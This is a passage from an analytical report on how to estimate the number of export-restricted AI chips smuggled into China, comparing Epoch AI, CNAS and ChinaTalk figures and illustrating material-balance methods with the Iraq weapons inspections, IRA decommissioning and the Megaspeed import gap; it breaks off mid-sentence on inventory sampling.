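Some evidence suggests that the rate is below 25 percent. A congresswoman said at a congressional hearing in February 2026 that BIS had only 11 officers checking buyers overseas (*US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*). A former Commerce Department employee alleges that enforcement officers found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia and that their directors did nothing (CBS News, *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*). Smuggling that officials know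 about but don't disclose isn't in K, so an outside analyst needs the share that becomes public, which is smaller than the share investigators know of.

The rate is even lower for recent shipments because cases take time to become public. US prosecutors charged a California man this October over shipments he allegedly made in 2023 and 2024. If two-year delays are common, Epoch AI's April 2026 list must have been missing many cases from 2025 that will eventually become public. Applying a single rate to both years would then understate how much smuggling grew.

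On the other hand, the largest schemes are probably the hardest to hide, because only a few suppliers can fill orders for thousands of servers. This matters because the formula uses the share of chips detected, which can be very different from the share of smugglers detected. If investigators had missed only Super Micro and Megaspeed, they would have found 10 of the 12 operations on Epoch AI's list but only 11 percent of the computing power. A detection rate for tax evaders or fraudulent companies may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for chips, even if the crimes are otherwise alike.

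World supply makes the highest totals unlikely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites a figure of 20 million H100e for all the chips leading designers have ever sold. The 2.8 million in the top right of the table would be 14 percent of that.

### Counting from the Chinese market

Epoch AI's other estimate doesn't need a detection rate for smuggling cases. It starts with the people who sell smuggled chips in China:

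T = sellers × chips per seller / share of chips that go through sellers

For 2024, the model uses CNAS's range of 38 to 150 sellers. Reporters found similar numbers that summer. According to Epoch AI, the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and the New York Times counted nearly 100 stores. The model's 95% interval for the number of chips each seller handles is 204 to 12,000 a year.

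The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, or 118,000 chips in total. But a few very large sellers raise the average above the median. If the volumes are lognormally distributed, the average seller handles about 2,700 chips and the total is around 200,000.

The simulated total depends on whether the sellers' volumes vary independently or together. If they vary independently, large and small sellers balance out, and the total is almost always near 200,000. If all sellers have good and bad years together, the median is near 118,000 and the range is very wide. Epoch AI considers the first range unrealistically narrow and the second unrealistically wide, so its model combines a shock that affects the whole market with further variation between sellers.

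The volume per seller is the weakest input. The Wall Street Journal found that many sellers handled only dozens of chips a month. At three dozen a month, or about 430 a year, 75 sellers would handle only about 32,000 chips a year. The estimate therefore depends on a minority of large dealers. There is some evidence for such dealers, as one seller told the New York Times about a single order for 2,000 chips.

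For 2025, Epoch AI widens its estimate of the number of sellers to between 20 and 200, because fewer reporters counted them. It also allows for much larger sellers between April and July, when Chinese companies couldn't legally import Nvidia's H20. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted chips reached China in those three months, and that one dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth.

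Converting such sums into chip counts requires a price. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, of which 55 percent are B200s. According to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*, the going price was around $489,000 for a rack the size of a large suitcase, about 50 percent more than in the United States. If each rack held eight chips, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 chips at that price. Cheaper H100s and H200s would explain some of the difference between the two estimates, but probably not all of it.

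The last step allows for companies that arrange their own imports without a dealer. Epoch AI assumes that 82 percent of smuggled chips go through dealers, with a 90 percent interval from 57 to 96 percent, so it raises the total by about a fifth. It argues that every known diversion case involved middlemen. However, a company that smuggles chips for its own use has no reason to advertise, so reporters would be less likely to hear of it, and the known cases can't show how common this is.

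Double counting could also make this total too high, as it probably did with the CNAS total for marketplace listings. Epoch AI describes no correction for batches resold between dealers. If the average chip passed through 1.5 dealers, the true total would be a third lower.

The resulting median is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines this with the 530,000 from the known cases to reach its overall median of 660,000. The two medians are fairly close, but their intervals are wide enough to overlap even if one median were three times the other.

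### CNAS and ChinaTalk

CNAS, whose estimate came first, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its simulation models two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large numbers of chips directly from server makers and send some of them to China. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up 1 to 40 percent of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a median of 10 percent.

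ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, extended this to 2025. It took over the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for the following year. Epoch AI's comparison puts all three in H100e:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
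| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk's total for both years contains a small inconsistency. It counts the 140,000 chips from 2024 as 140,000 H100e, assuming nearly all were H100s or H200s. In the CNAS model, about a third of those chips were A100s, so CNAS's 2024 figure is only 103,000 H100e. With that figure, ChinaTalk's total would be 415,000.

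Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled compute for 2025 is 54 percent higher than ChinaTalk's. More than half of that gap comes from the number of chips, which Epoch AI puts at 280,000 and ChinaTalk at 216,000. The rest comes from the type of chip, because Epoch AI assumes that about half were Blackwells. Readers also confuse chip counts with H100 equivalents (H100e). CBS News reported that between 290,000 and 1.6 million chips had been smuggled, but those figures are in H100e. Epoch AI's range for actual chips is 211,000 to 1.1 million.

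These estimates aren't independent, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its number of sellers and most of its volumes per seller from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the size of the Chinese market, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

ChinaTalk estimated China's total usable computing power, including chips rented abroad, at 2.8 million H100e. A colleague's independent estimate, based on the needs of Chinese AI models, was almost the same. The agreement is only a weak check on the number of smuggled chips, because smuggled chips make up just 16 percent of the total. If there were twice as many, the total would rise to about 3.25 million, still well inside ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

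Counting only what appears in official records gives far smaller numbers. C4ADS, an American nonprofit, looked for restricted chips in Chinese institutions' purchases between July 2025 and January 2026 and found 56, worth $1.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. C4ADS counted only chips that the records explicitly mentioned. This is good evidence that particular institutions bought restricted chips, but it is almost no help in estimating the total, because a smuggler's largest customers are unlikely to publish tenders.

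### Official figures and Nvidia's position

The US government hasn't published an estimate of how many chips have been smuggled, and the closest thing to one is a figure in the press. In *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse*, Dent (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that US officials now think smugglers have moved at least 115,000 restricted chips.

That is a quarter of Epoch AI's median of 466,000 chips, but the two figures may not conflict. Officials who add up the cases they find credible are estimating K × r, without dividing by a detection rate. The equivalent figure from Epoch AI's table is about 112,000 chips before applying the general accuracy factor, using the midpoints of the ranges for Super Micro and Megaspeed. The words "or more" also suggest a minimum.

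Officials have publicly confirmed the smuggling without giving numbers. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at the Commerce Department, told Congress in February that "there is chip smuggling, it is going on". In November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, agreed that chips had ended up where they should not have, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Intelligence Chief Acknowledges Restricted US AI Chips Reached China*.

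Nvidia's position on smuggling has changed. In 2025 Jensen Huang called diversion implausible because the servers are as tall as a wardrobe and as heavy as an elephant, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. He first publicly acknowledged the smuggling in his Senate testimony this December, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed resale far down the supply chain, by "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

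Huang didn't say how many chips had reached China. Two days after the hearing, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis concluded that the scale "remains unknown", according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia's earlier denials were not much use as an estimate either, because a company that sells mainly to server makers and cloud companies may see no evidence of diversion that happens several sales later.

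### Cases since April 2026

Two prosecutions since Epoch AI's report add chips to K. In the first, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people on 24 August over 130 servers with B300 chips, another Blackwell model. They allege that 74 reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Taiwanese authorities seized the other 56, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*.

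With eight chips each, the 74 servers would hold 592 chips. At 2.5 H100e per chip, the rate for the similar B200, that is about 1,500 H100e. The 56 seized servers are 43 percent of the total in this case, but this share can't serve as a seizure rate for the whole trade, which includes shipments nobody has discovered.

The second case is larger. On 1 October US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The announcement gives the servers' value but little information about the number of chips. One purchase allows a rough estimate. Lui allegedly bought 27 servers with H100s for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally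 shipping Nvidia chips to China*. If the rest cost the same and held eight chips each, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or 8,500 chips. If the $300 million is instead what Chinese customers paid, at a markup of 50 percent, there were about 5,700 chips.

Together the two cases add at most about 10,000 H100e to the 282,000 in Epoch AI's table. Some of the 10,000 may not belong in the total, because the Taiwanese servers may have arrived in 2026, after the period Epoch AI covers, and Lui may have supplied some of the anonymous brokers already on its list.

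Adding a new case to the formula can require raising the detection rate. The formula already allowed for smuggling that nobody had found, and Lui's shipments of 8,500 chips were presumably part of it. If so, the total stays at about 610,000 H100e, and the detection rate rises from 25 to 26 percent. Leaving the rate at 25 percent would add about 27,000 H100e to the total, after applying the 80 percent accuracy factor to Lui's chips.

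If a case is big enough, this choice affects the estimate more than anything else in the calculation. Grunewald cites a report by The Information in which two people who know Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, say she helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion that took about 240,000 banned chips into China. Nobody has said how many of these chips passed through Megaspeed. The allegation works out at about $31,000 a chip, less than Lui allegedly paid for H100s, so either most of the chips were older models or one of the two figures is wrong.

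If the allegation is true, this network alone moved more than half as many chips as Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000. Dividing the network's total by a 25 percent detection rate would imply 960,000 chips, close to the top of Epoch AI's range, before adding any other case. It would make more sense to conclude that the public now knows about a much larger share of the smuggling than it did in April. The estimated total should still rise somewhat, because finding one network this large makes it more likely that others exist. After the Super Micro charges, for example, ChinaTalk raised the lower bound of its estimate for 2025, and the median rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

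## Comparing supply records with what can be located

Scaling up from known cases requires guessing how much smuggling has gone undetected. Investigators who already suspect a particular buyer can instead do a material balance, which compares what the buyer received with what it can still show or account for. This can reveal that goods are missing, but not where they went.

### Calculating the gap

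The calculation is a subtraction:

G = R − F − U − X − T

R is everything the actor received or made over some period. F is what inspectors have found, and U is what the actor has used up. X and T again stand for losses and transfers. G is the gap, the amount unaccounted for.

Figures for R should come from suppliers or customs officers where possible, because the actor could leave items off its own list. The buyer's tax records can also help. Chinese invoices show that Sharetronic, a firm that sells and rents AI servers, sold 276 Super Micro and 32 Dell servers to a Shenzhen subsidiary for about $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. The sale was within one corporate group, so the group's receipts should include those servers only once.

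Every entry has an error, and all the errors end up in the gap. Suppose a company received 1,000 servers, inspectors found 800, and papers show that it sold 100 and scrapped 40. The gap is 60. If the standard errors of these four figures are 30, 10, 20 and 10, and the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(30² + 10² + 20² + 10²) ≈ 39

The 90% interval runs from about −4 to 124, so counting errors alone could explain all 60 missing servers. The error depends on the size of the entries rather than the size of the gap, so small gaps in large accounts are hard to interpret.

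Some errors affect both the receipts and the finds. For example, an analyst might convert both into chips by assuming eight chips per server. If that assumption is wrong, the gap between them will be the wrong size, but the error can't create a gap where none exists. If the finds are already counted in chips and only the receipts need converting, the same error can create a gap.

If the receipts are complete, the actor holds at least F and at most F + G. The exact amount depends on whether the missing goods still exist and who has them, and determining that requires other evidence.

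### Iraq's Scud missiles

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to check that Iraq had done so. Iraq declared that it had imported 819 Scud-type missiles, and the supplier gave UNSCOM its delivery data and the serial numbers of engines and other parts. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999) sets out what happened to them:

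| Fate of the missiles | Number | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training and other use before 1980 | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| Iran–Iraq War | 516 | Iraqi documents; outside sources confirmed some launches |
| Tests and experiments | 69 | Iraqi documents; outside sources confirmed some launches |
| Gulf War | 93 | Iraqi documents; outside sources confirmed nearly all launches |
| Destruction under UN supervision, 1991 | 48 | Inspectors were present |
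| Secret destruction by Iraq, 1991 | 85 | Inspectors dug up engine remains from 83 |

The rows add up to 819 missiles, of which 817 are accounted for because inspectors couldn't find two engines. The balance is less precise than it looks, because 63 percent of the missiles are in the row for the Iran–Iraq War. If Iraq's records overstated those launches by only 2 percent, Iraq could have kept ten missiles without creating a gap.

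The gap had once been far larger. In November 1991 a UNSCOM spokesman said 300 of about 800 Scuds were unaccounted for, after subtracting those fired in the war and those the UN had destroyed, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). The inspectors disagreed about what this meant, and some thought the missiles might no longer exist. The US Department of Defense reports that the following year the US director of central intelligence said Iraq had kept "perhaps hundreds", and his successor put the number at 100 to 200. Israeli sources suggested as many as 100, and in mid-1996 an Iraqi general who had defected said he believed Iraq had about 40.

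In March 1992, Iraq admitted that it had secretly destroyed missiles the previous year, and UNSCOM later excavated the remains. This evidence still needed checking because, according to UNSCOM (1998), Iraq had planted, moved and removed pieces of destroyed weapons at some of the sites.

Commentators sometimes assumed that Iraq still had whatever was unaccounted for. In an analysis written while inspectors were still working, The Washington Institute said that small but significant quantities of weapons "remain unaccounted for", then in the next sentence described Iraq as "believed to possess" an operational missile force.

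Iraqi officials apparently prepared their declaration to the UN by interviewing more than 100 witnesses rather than by matching serial numbers. After the 2003 invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group recovered Iraqi papers that listed all 819 Scud missiles by serial number and fate. The papers accounted for 816 missiles and tried to explain the other three. In one case, technicians had swapped engines before a test flight in December 1990. In the other two, inspectors had seen parts in the debris in 1992 but couldn't find them again in 1996. One of those parts had an illegible number, and none of the suggested readings matched a missile Iraq had received. The group considered both cases incomplete but concluded that Iraq had probably kept no Scuds after 1991, according to a summary by UNMOVIC (2004), the UN commission that replaced UNSCOM.

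Copying errors can create gaps of this size. The published list of missiles delivered in 1984 includes number 831347 between 841342 and 841354, almost certainly a misprint for 841347. Anyone matching engines against the list would have found 831347 missing and 841347 not listed as delivered to Iraq.

The list also shows why a maker's serial numbers can't be used to work out how much one customer holds. The 45 missiles that Iraq received in 1974 have numbers from 742504 to 742699. The formula for a series with an unknown start would give a total of about 203. The Soviet Union must have either skipped the other numbers in that range or sent the missiles that carried them elsewhere.

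UNSCOM made separate balances for the missiles, warheads, propellant and launchers that a missile force needs. It couldn't find remains of about 50 warheads that Iraq said it had destroyed, and Iraq produced no inventory to support its claim that it had destroyed more than 500 tonnes of propellant. The propellant worried UNSCOM because it was useful only for these missiles. But inspectors had identified remains of all ten imported combat launchers, and only two imported missiles were missing. A hidden force would have needed all four components, so the gap in warheads alone was a poor guide to its size.

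Iraq had also built its own missiles. Its inventory listed seven that it said it had destroyed, but inspectors found no remains of them. The Australian Parliament's *The Material Balance of Iraq’s Weapons of Mass Destruction* therefore lists nine missiles as unaccounted for. Both totals are correct, but they cover different sets of missiles.

### Iraq's chemical weapons

The chemical balance was much harder to close. Iraq declared that it had 127,941 bombs, shells, rockets and warheads for chemical or biological use in January 1991. UNSCOM's *Status of the Verification of Iraq's Chemical Weapons Programme* divides them into three groups:

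| Iraq's account | Munitions declared | Listed as uncertain or unaccounted for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remained after the Gulf War | 56,281 | None, apart from small counting differences |
| Destroyed during the Gulf War | 41,998 | 2,550 |
| Destroyed by Iraq in secret | 29,662 | 16,000 |

The last column adds up to about 18,550, or one munition in seven. Only about 650 of these had been filled with chemical or biological agents. Most of the rest were empty rockets that Iraq said it had melted down. Inspectors were shown metal ingots but couldn't tell how many rockets they had come from.

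The size of the gap depends on what evidence counts, so a single figure should be reported with the rule that produced it. The Australian Parliament's tables, which use the same UNSCOM data, give shortfalls of 2,552, 5,629 and 24,177 munitions in different places. The lowest figure subtracts rockets that were too badly damaged to count or that Iraq said it had melted. The highest subtracts only the munitions in UNSCOM's rounded totals of what it had accepted.

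In some rows, inspectors found more than Iraq had declared. They counted 7,305 empty rockets where Iraq had listed 6,880, and they supervised the destruction of 576 tonnes of one chemical although the calculation showed only 477 remaining. A surplus can't be a hidden stock, so it gives a rough measure of the error in the records, here 6 percent and 21 percent.

Errors of that size could easily explain another large gap. Iraq declared that it had made or bought about 20,150 tonnes of the main ingredients for chemical weapons and used 14,500, which should have left 5,650. It declared that it had only 3,915 tonnes in January 1991, which was 1,735 fewer. If the totals for supply and use each had a standard error of 10 percent, the standard error of their difference would be about 2,500 tonnes. Iraq blamed the gap on poor records of deliveries, use and leaks. UNSCOM couldn't check several thousand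 tonnes of the purchases because the foreign suppliers hadn't given it the information.

Lowering the figure for past use can widen the gap as much as raising the figure for receipts. In July 1998 inspectors found an air-force document showing that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Iraqi officials took the document away from the chief inspector. If the document was right, and Iraq had made as many bombs as it claimed, it should have had about 6,000 more left in 1991 than its declarations implied.

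By February 2003 Iraq had handed over a document, probably the same one, which suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council not to jump to the conclusion that the agent existed, although he couldn't rule it out. After the invasion, he repeated the warning about missing items, according to UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003).

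The Iraq Survey Group found no stocks. UNMOVIC reports that the group's searches turned up 53 chemical munitions, all made before 1991, and that the group judged Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Most of the gap therefore seems to have come from bad records and weapons that no longer existed.

Some of the missing items may still have been in Iraq's hands. Iraq said it had lost 550 shells filled with mustard agent shortly after the Gulf War, but the Survey Group heard that the Special Republican Guard still had them in March 2003. Nobody has confirmed this second account. The shells would have mattered, because the agent in a dozen mustard shells found in 1997 and 1998 was still 94 to 97 percent pure.

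The anthrax gap had another explanation. The Survey Group found that Iraq had probably made thousands of litres more anthrax than it declared, as inspectors had rightly suspected. But most of the people the group interviewed said that Iraq had destroyed the anthrax in 1991, so even an accurate estimate of production would have overstated what Iraq still held.

A balance can also mislead when its two sides match. UNSCOM warned that in many cases it had accepted Iraq's declared totals without verifying them. Until July 1995 Iraq denied having had any offensive biological programme, so there was no declared stock from which anything could be missing. Even in 1999 UNSCOM wouldn't draw up a biological balance, because it had no firm figures for either side.

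### Libyan weapons and the Provisional IRA

The Provisional IRA, a paramilitary group that fought British rule in Northern Ireland, got many of its weapons from Libya. In 1992 Libya was under sanctions over the Lockerbie airliner bombing and wanted better relations with Britain, so it disclosed what it had sent. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Libya had sent one shipment in 1973 and four in 1985 and 1986.

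Irish officials had already tried to estimate the size of these deliveries. In October 1987 French authorities had intercepted a further shipment of about 150 tonnes aboard a cargo ship, the *Eksund*. Those weapons never reached the IRA, but they showed what Libya was sending. A confidential memo in the National Archives of Ireland (1990) puts the four earlier deliveries at about 100 tonnes and suggests their contents were probably similar to the *Eksund*'s cargo. By then the authorities had recovered more than 300 of the Kalashnikov rifles, and the IRA had used or lost more than a tonne of Semtex, a plastic explosive. Counting the *Eksund* cargo as delivered would have raised the estimate of what the IRA received from about 100 tonnes to about 250.

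Libya's list provided a test of this work. O'Dea (1992), an assistant commissioner of the Irish police, wrote that the shipments corresponded "quite accurately" to the force's latest assessments. The match is encouraging for anyone estimating past deliveries from a seized cargo, scattered finds and intelligence, but it doesn't prove that the list was complete, since the list and the assessments could both have missed the same shipment. The Irish navy also seized a Libyan arms cargo aboard the *Claudia* in 1973. If this is the shipment listed for that year, those weapons should not be counted as received.

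Investigators can count a cache against a supplier's deliveries only if they can tell where the weapons came from. In April 1986 US officials wanted to know whether an IRA dump discovered in Sligo contained Libyan arms, according to The Irish News' *Libya wanted IRA to attack Britain in return for arms* (2014). Any rifles in the dump that Libya had supplied would reduce the number still missing from its deliveries, while any from another supplier would show that the IRA had other sources.

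By 2005 the IRA had agreed to give up its weapons. Peace Accords Matrix's *Disarmament* gives the security forces' estimates of what it then held, which we can set beside Libya's list:

| Item | Libyan deliveries | Estimated IRA stock, 2005 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rifles | 1,450 | 1,000 | 450 |
| Semtex | 5.8 tonnes | 2 tonnes | 3.8 tonnes |
| Rocket-propelled-grenade launchers | 36 | 11 | 25 |
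| Surface-to-air missiles | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Flame-throwers | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Detonators | 1,080 | 1,200 | −120 |

The difference for rifles is plausible, since the authorities had recovered more than 300 by 1990 and had another 15 years to find more. To produce the difference shown for Semtex, the IRA and the police would have had to use or seize nearly three tonnes between 1990 and 2005. The detonators can't all have come from the listed shipments. Other suppliers probably provided some of the rifles too, in which case more than 450 of the Libyan rifles were gone. The comparison isn't a fully independent check, because the security forces may have started their estimates from Libya's list.

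The Independent International Commission on Decommissioning (IICD) supervised the destruction of the IRA's weapons. The Irish Times' *De Chastelain says IRA has disposed of 'all arms'* reports that British and Irish security forces had given the commission estimates that agreed with each other. In September 2005 the IICD announced that its inventory was consistent with those estimates and that it was satisfied it had seen the whole arsenal.

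However, the security forces had estimated a range for each type of weapon, as the IICD's chairman, General John de Chastelain, explained in the *Transcript of Press Conference given by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (2005). If they had estimated between 800 and 1,200 rifles and the IRA had handed over 850, that would have been consistent with the estimate, but the IRA could still have kept 350. The IICD didn't publish the ranges or the inventory, so outsiders couldn't tell how strict the test had been.

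De Chastelain gave several reasons not to expect an exact match. The IRA had fired rounds in training, splinter groups had taken some weapons, and some hiding places had probably been lost when the person responsible died. Police had also found about 10,000 rounds in Belfast after the security forces made their estimates. The law didn't allow the commissioners to record serial numbers, so they couldn't match individual weapons to deliveries.

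The IICD therefore relied partly on other evidence. Much of the ammunition arrived loose and in many calibres, which suggested that the IRA had gathered it from small caches and individual members. The commissioners had also heard that members were searching the country for weapons. When the commissioners asked the IRA whether it had handed over everything, it said it had. De Chastelain believed this but accepted that someone might one day find an arms dump in a field.

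### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that the United States blacklisted in November 2026, is the clearest case of a material balance for AI chips. Malaysian and Indonesian customs records show that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed servers and racks equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs, about 50,000 fewer than the import figure.

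Ordinary counting errors are unlikely to explain the gap. If each figure had a standard error of 5 percent, the standard error of the gap would be about 8,000 GPUs, or about a sixth of the gap itself. Either one of the counts must have left out or wrongly included a large group of chips, or the chips must have gone somewhere else.

Several innocent explanations are possible:

- **Chips in storage.** Nvidia's count covered the sites it visited, and Megaspeed may have kept other chips in warehouses. In Malaysia, US workers found some of its Nvidia orders still in boxes, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025).
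- **Different dates.** Megaspeed imported about 4,500 GPUs a month on average, if we assume 30 months of trading. If Nvidia finished counting three months before the import records end, about 14,000 GPUs could have arrived in between, or more if purchases were growing.
- **Double counting.** A server that Megaspeed moved from Malaysia to Indonesia could appear as an import in both countries.
- **Returns and legal sales.** Megaspeed may have sent faulty servers back or sold some to customers who were allowed to buy them.

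Each explanation would leave records, such as warehouse receipts, export declarations or return papers, which could show which one is right, particularly if they include serial numbers. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the missing chips in other warehouses. This supports the first explanation, but outsiders can't check the claim without a list of those chips.

Megaspeed rejects the allegations. It says it operates from Singapore and follows all applicable rules, including US export controls, according to a news summary carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. But Megaspeed emerged from 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China*, and C4ADS (2026) calls Megaspeed's ownership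 opaque. Chinese ties might give a company a motive to divert chips, but they don't affect the count.

Megaspeed leases computing capacity at many of its sites to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, but rented chips that stay in Malaysia still count towards Megaspeed's holdings.

If both counts were accurate and covered the same date, Megaspeed held between 86,000 and 136,000 GPUs. For an estimate of China's holdings, the gap between the counts gives only a range of zero to 50,000, which Epoch AI uses.

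### Gaps in trade statistics

Investigators can also use trade statistics to draw up a balance for a whole country. Taiwan assembles many AI servers, so its export records give some idea of what Malaysia receives. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) relays figures that a user of the social network X took from Taiwanese government data. They put Malaysia's GPU imports at $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025. The total for all of 2024 was $4.88 billion.

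This growth doesn't show that chips went on to China. Malaysia was itself one of the world's fastest-growing data-centre markets, with more than $25 billion of investment from companies including Microsoft and ByteDance, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia Chip Flows Under Scrutiny As Malaysia Moves To Tighten Regulations*. Investigators would need to know how many of the servers stayed in Malaysia.

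Analysts can look for onward shipments by comparing the exporting and importing countries' records of the same trade. Suppose China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Diversion could produce this $3.2 billion gap if exporters hid the destination from Malaysian customs and importers declared the servers in China, where selling them isn't illegal.

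Trade statistics often disagree even when the forms are filled in correctly. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the last destination they know of. If a Malaysian factory sold servers to a distributor in Hong Kong, which then sold them to a company in Shenzhen, China would record an import from Malaysia and Malaysia would record an export to Hong Kong. An analyst could test whether this explains a gap between the two countries' records by counting Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore as exports to China and seeing whether the gap shrinks.

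The two countries may also classify the same goods differently. One customs office might count a server without its processors as a computer, while the other counts it as parts. Goods that pass through a free-trade zone may be missing from one country's statistics. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January is recorded in different years, though this matters less over a two-year period. Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values don't, but these typically add only a few percent and couldn't explain the difference between $0.6 billion and $3.8 billion.

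Even a gap that remained after all these checks wouldn't show how many AI chips were smuggled. Most kinds of server are legal to sell to China, and the category doesn't separate servers with restricted chips from the rest. The gap could also be too small, because servers that smugglers declared as tea or toys wouldn't appear in China's server imports.

Malaysia's two large seizures in 2026 were worth about $25 million, less than 1 percent of the $3.2 billion gap in this example. The gap may be mostly legal trade, and the seizures came after the period it covers, so this percentage doesn't measure how much of the smuggling customs officers caught. In the earlier Singapore case, prosecutors charged three people with fraud over $390 million worth of servers, about 15 times the value of the two seizures combined. The prosecutors suspected that the servers had gone to China through Malaysia.

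Individual shipment records are better evidence than national totals because they can identify the product and the companies. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 on average, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip H100 server. Shipments like these therefore can't account for much of the trade that Epoch AI estimates.

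Malaysia's own monitoring could eventually provide the missing data on where the hardware is. Its trade minister said in 2025 that the United States wanted the country to track every shipment of Nvidia chips and make sure the servers reached the intended data centres.

### Checking the electricity supply

A company can't run more servers than it has electricity for. This gives investigators a check on a suspicious buyer even if they can't get inside its buildings:

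Most servers it can run = available power / power per server

An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, and a B200 server about 14. Cooling and other equipment typically add 20 to 40 percent. Data-centre operators sometimes state capacity with this overhead and sometimes without it, so the analyst has to find out which figure they mean.

This could be useful in the Super Micro case, where prosecutors allege that the buyer, which they call Company-1, lacked the capacity for so many servers. Epoch AI counts about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. They would fill about 10,000 eight-chip servers, which would draw up to 120 megawatts before cooling. If Company-1 had, say, 20 megawatts available for servers, it could have run at most 2,000 of the H100 servers at full power. Servers often draw less than their maximum, but even at 7 kilowatts each, it could have run only about 2,900.

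The same check applies to Megaspeed, which Epoch AI believes is a different company from Company-1. Its 136,000 imported GPUs would need 170 to 240 megawatts, depending on the model, while the 86,000 that Nvidia found would need 110 to 150. Bloomberg found a gap between the data-centre capacity that Megaspeed declared and the hardware it imported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. The gap is consistent with diversion, but also with the servers found in boxes in Malaysia, which needed no power.

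A supplier such as Nvidia can reasonably object that growth plans are not evidence of diversion. Cloud companies order servers before their buildings are finished, and have good reason to order early when chips are scarce. They can also rent space in other companies' data centres, which won't appear in their declared capacity. A shortage of power on one date therefore shows only that the company wasn't running all its servers at its known sites.

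Investigators can test the growth explanation by asking for the construction schedule, the grid-connection agreement and the leases for the planned sites, then comparing the servers' delivery dates with the dates when power would be available. A gap of a few months would be normal, but a gap of two years would be much harder to explain, because idle servers earn the company nothing and lose value as newer chips come out.

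Metered electricity use is better evidence that the servers are there than having enough data centre capacity, since a company could lease a data centre and leave it half empty. The replica servers that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case would have used almost no power, so low electricity bills could have revealed that something was wrong even if every rack looked full.

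## Inspecting a declared inventory

Errors in an inspection carry over into the material balance. Prosecutors allege that the 2,107 servers Super Micro's staff counted in August 2025 were replicas. If so, a balance that included them as real servers would have understated the gap by 2,107.

Inspectors usually start with a declared inventory, which is the owner's list of its machines and their locations. They can establish whether the listed machines exist, are genuine and are in the right place. This doesn't reveal machines that the owner left off the list, so a successful inspection gives only a minimum for the owner's holdings. Inspection is more informative about a suspected reseller. If a company received 2,107 servers and inspectors find those same servers on its premises, none of them has gone to China, whatever else the company owns.

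### How many machines to test

Inspectors rarely have time to test every machine, so they test a random sample. Suppose the list has N machines, D of them are fake, and the inspector tests n. The chance that the sample contains no fakes is

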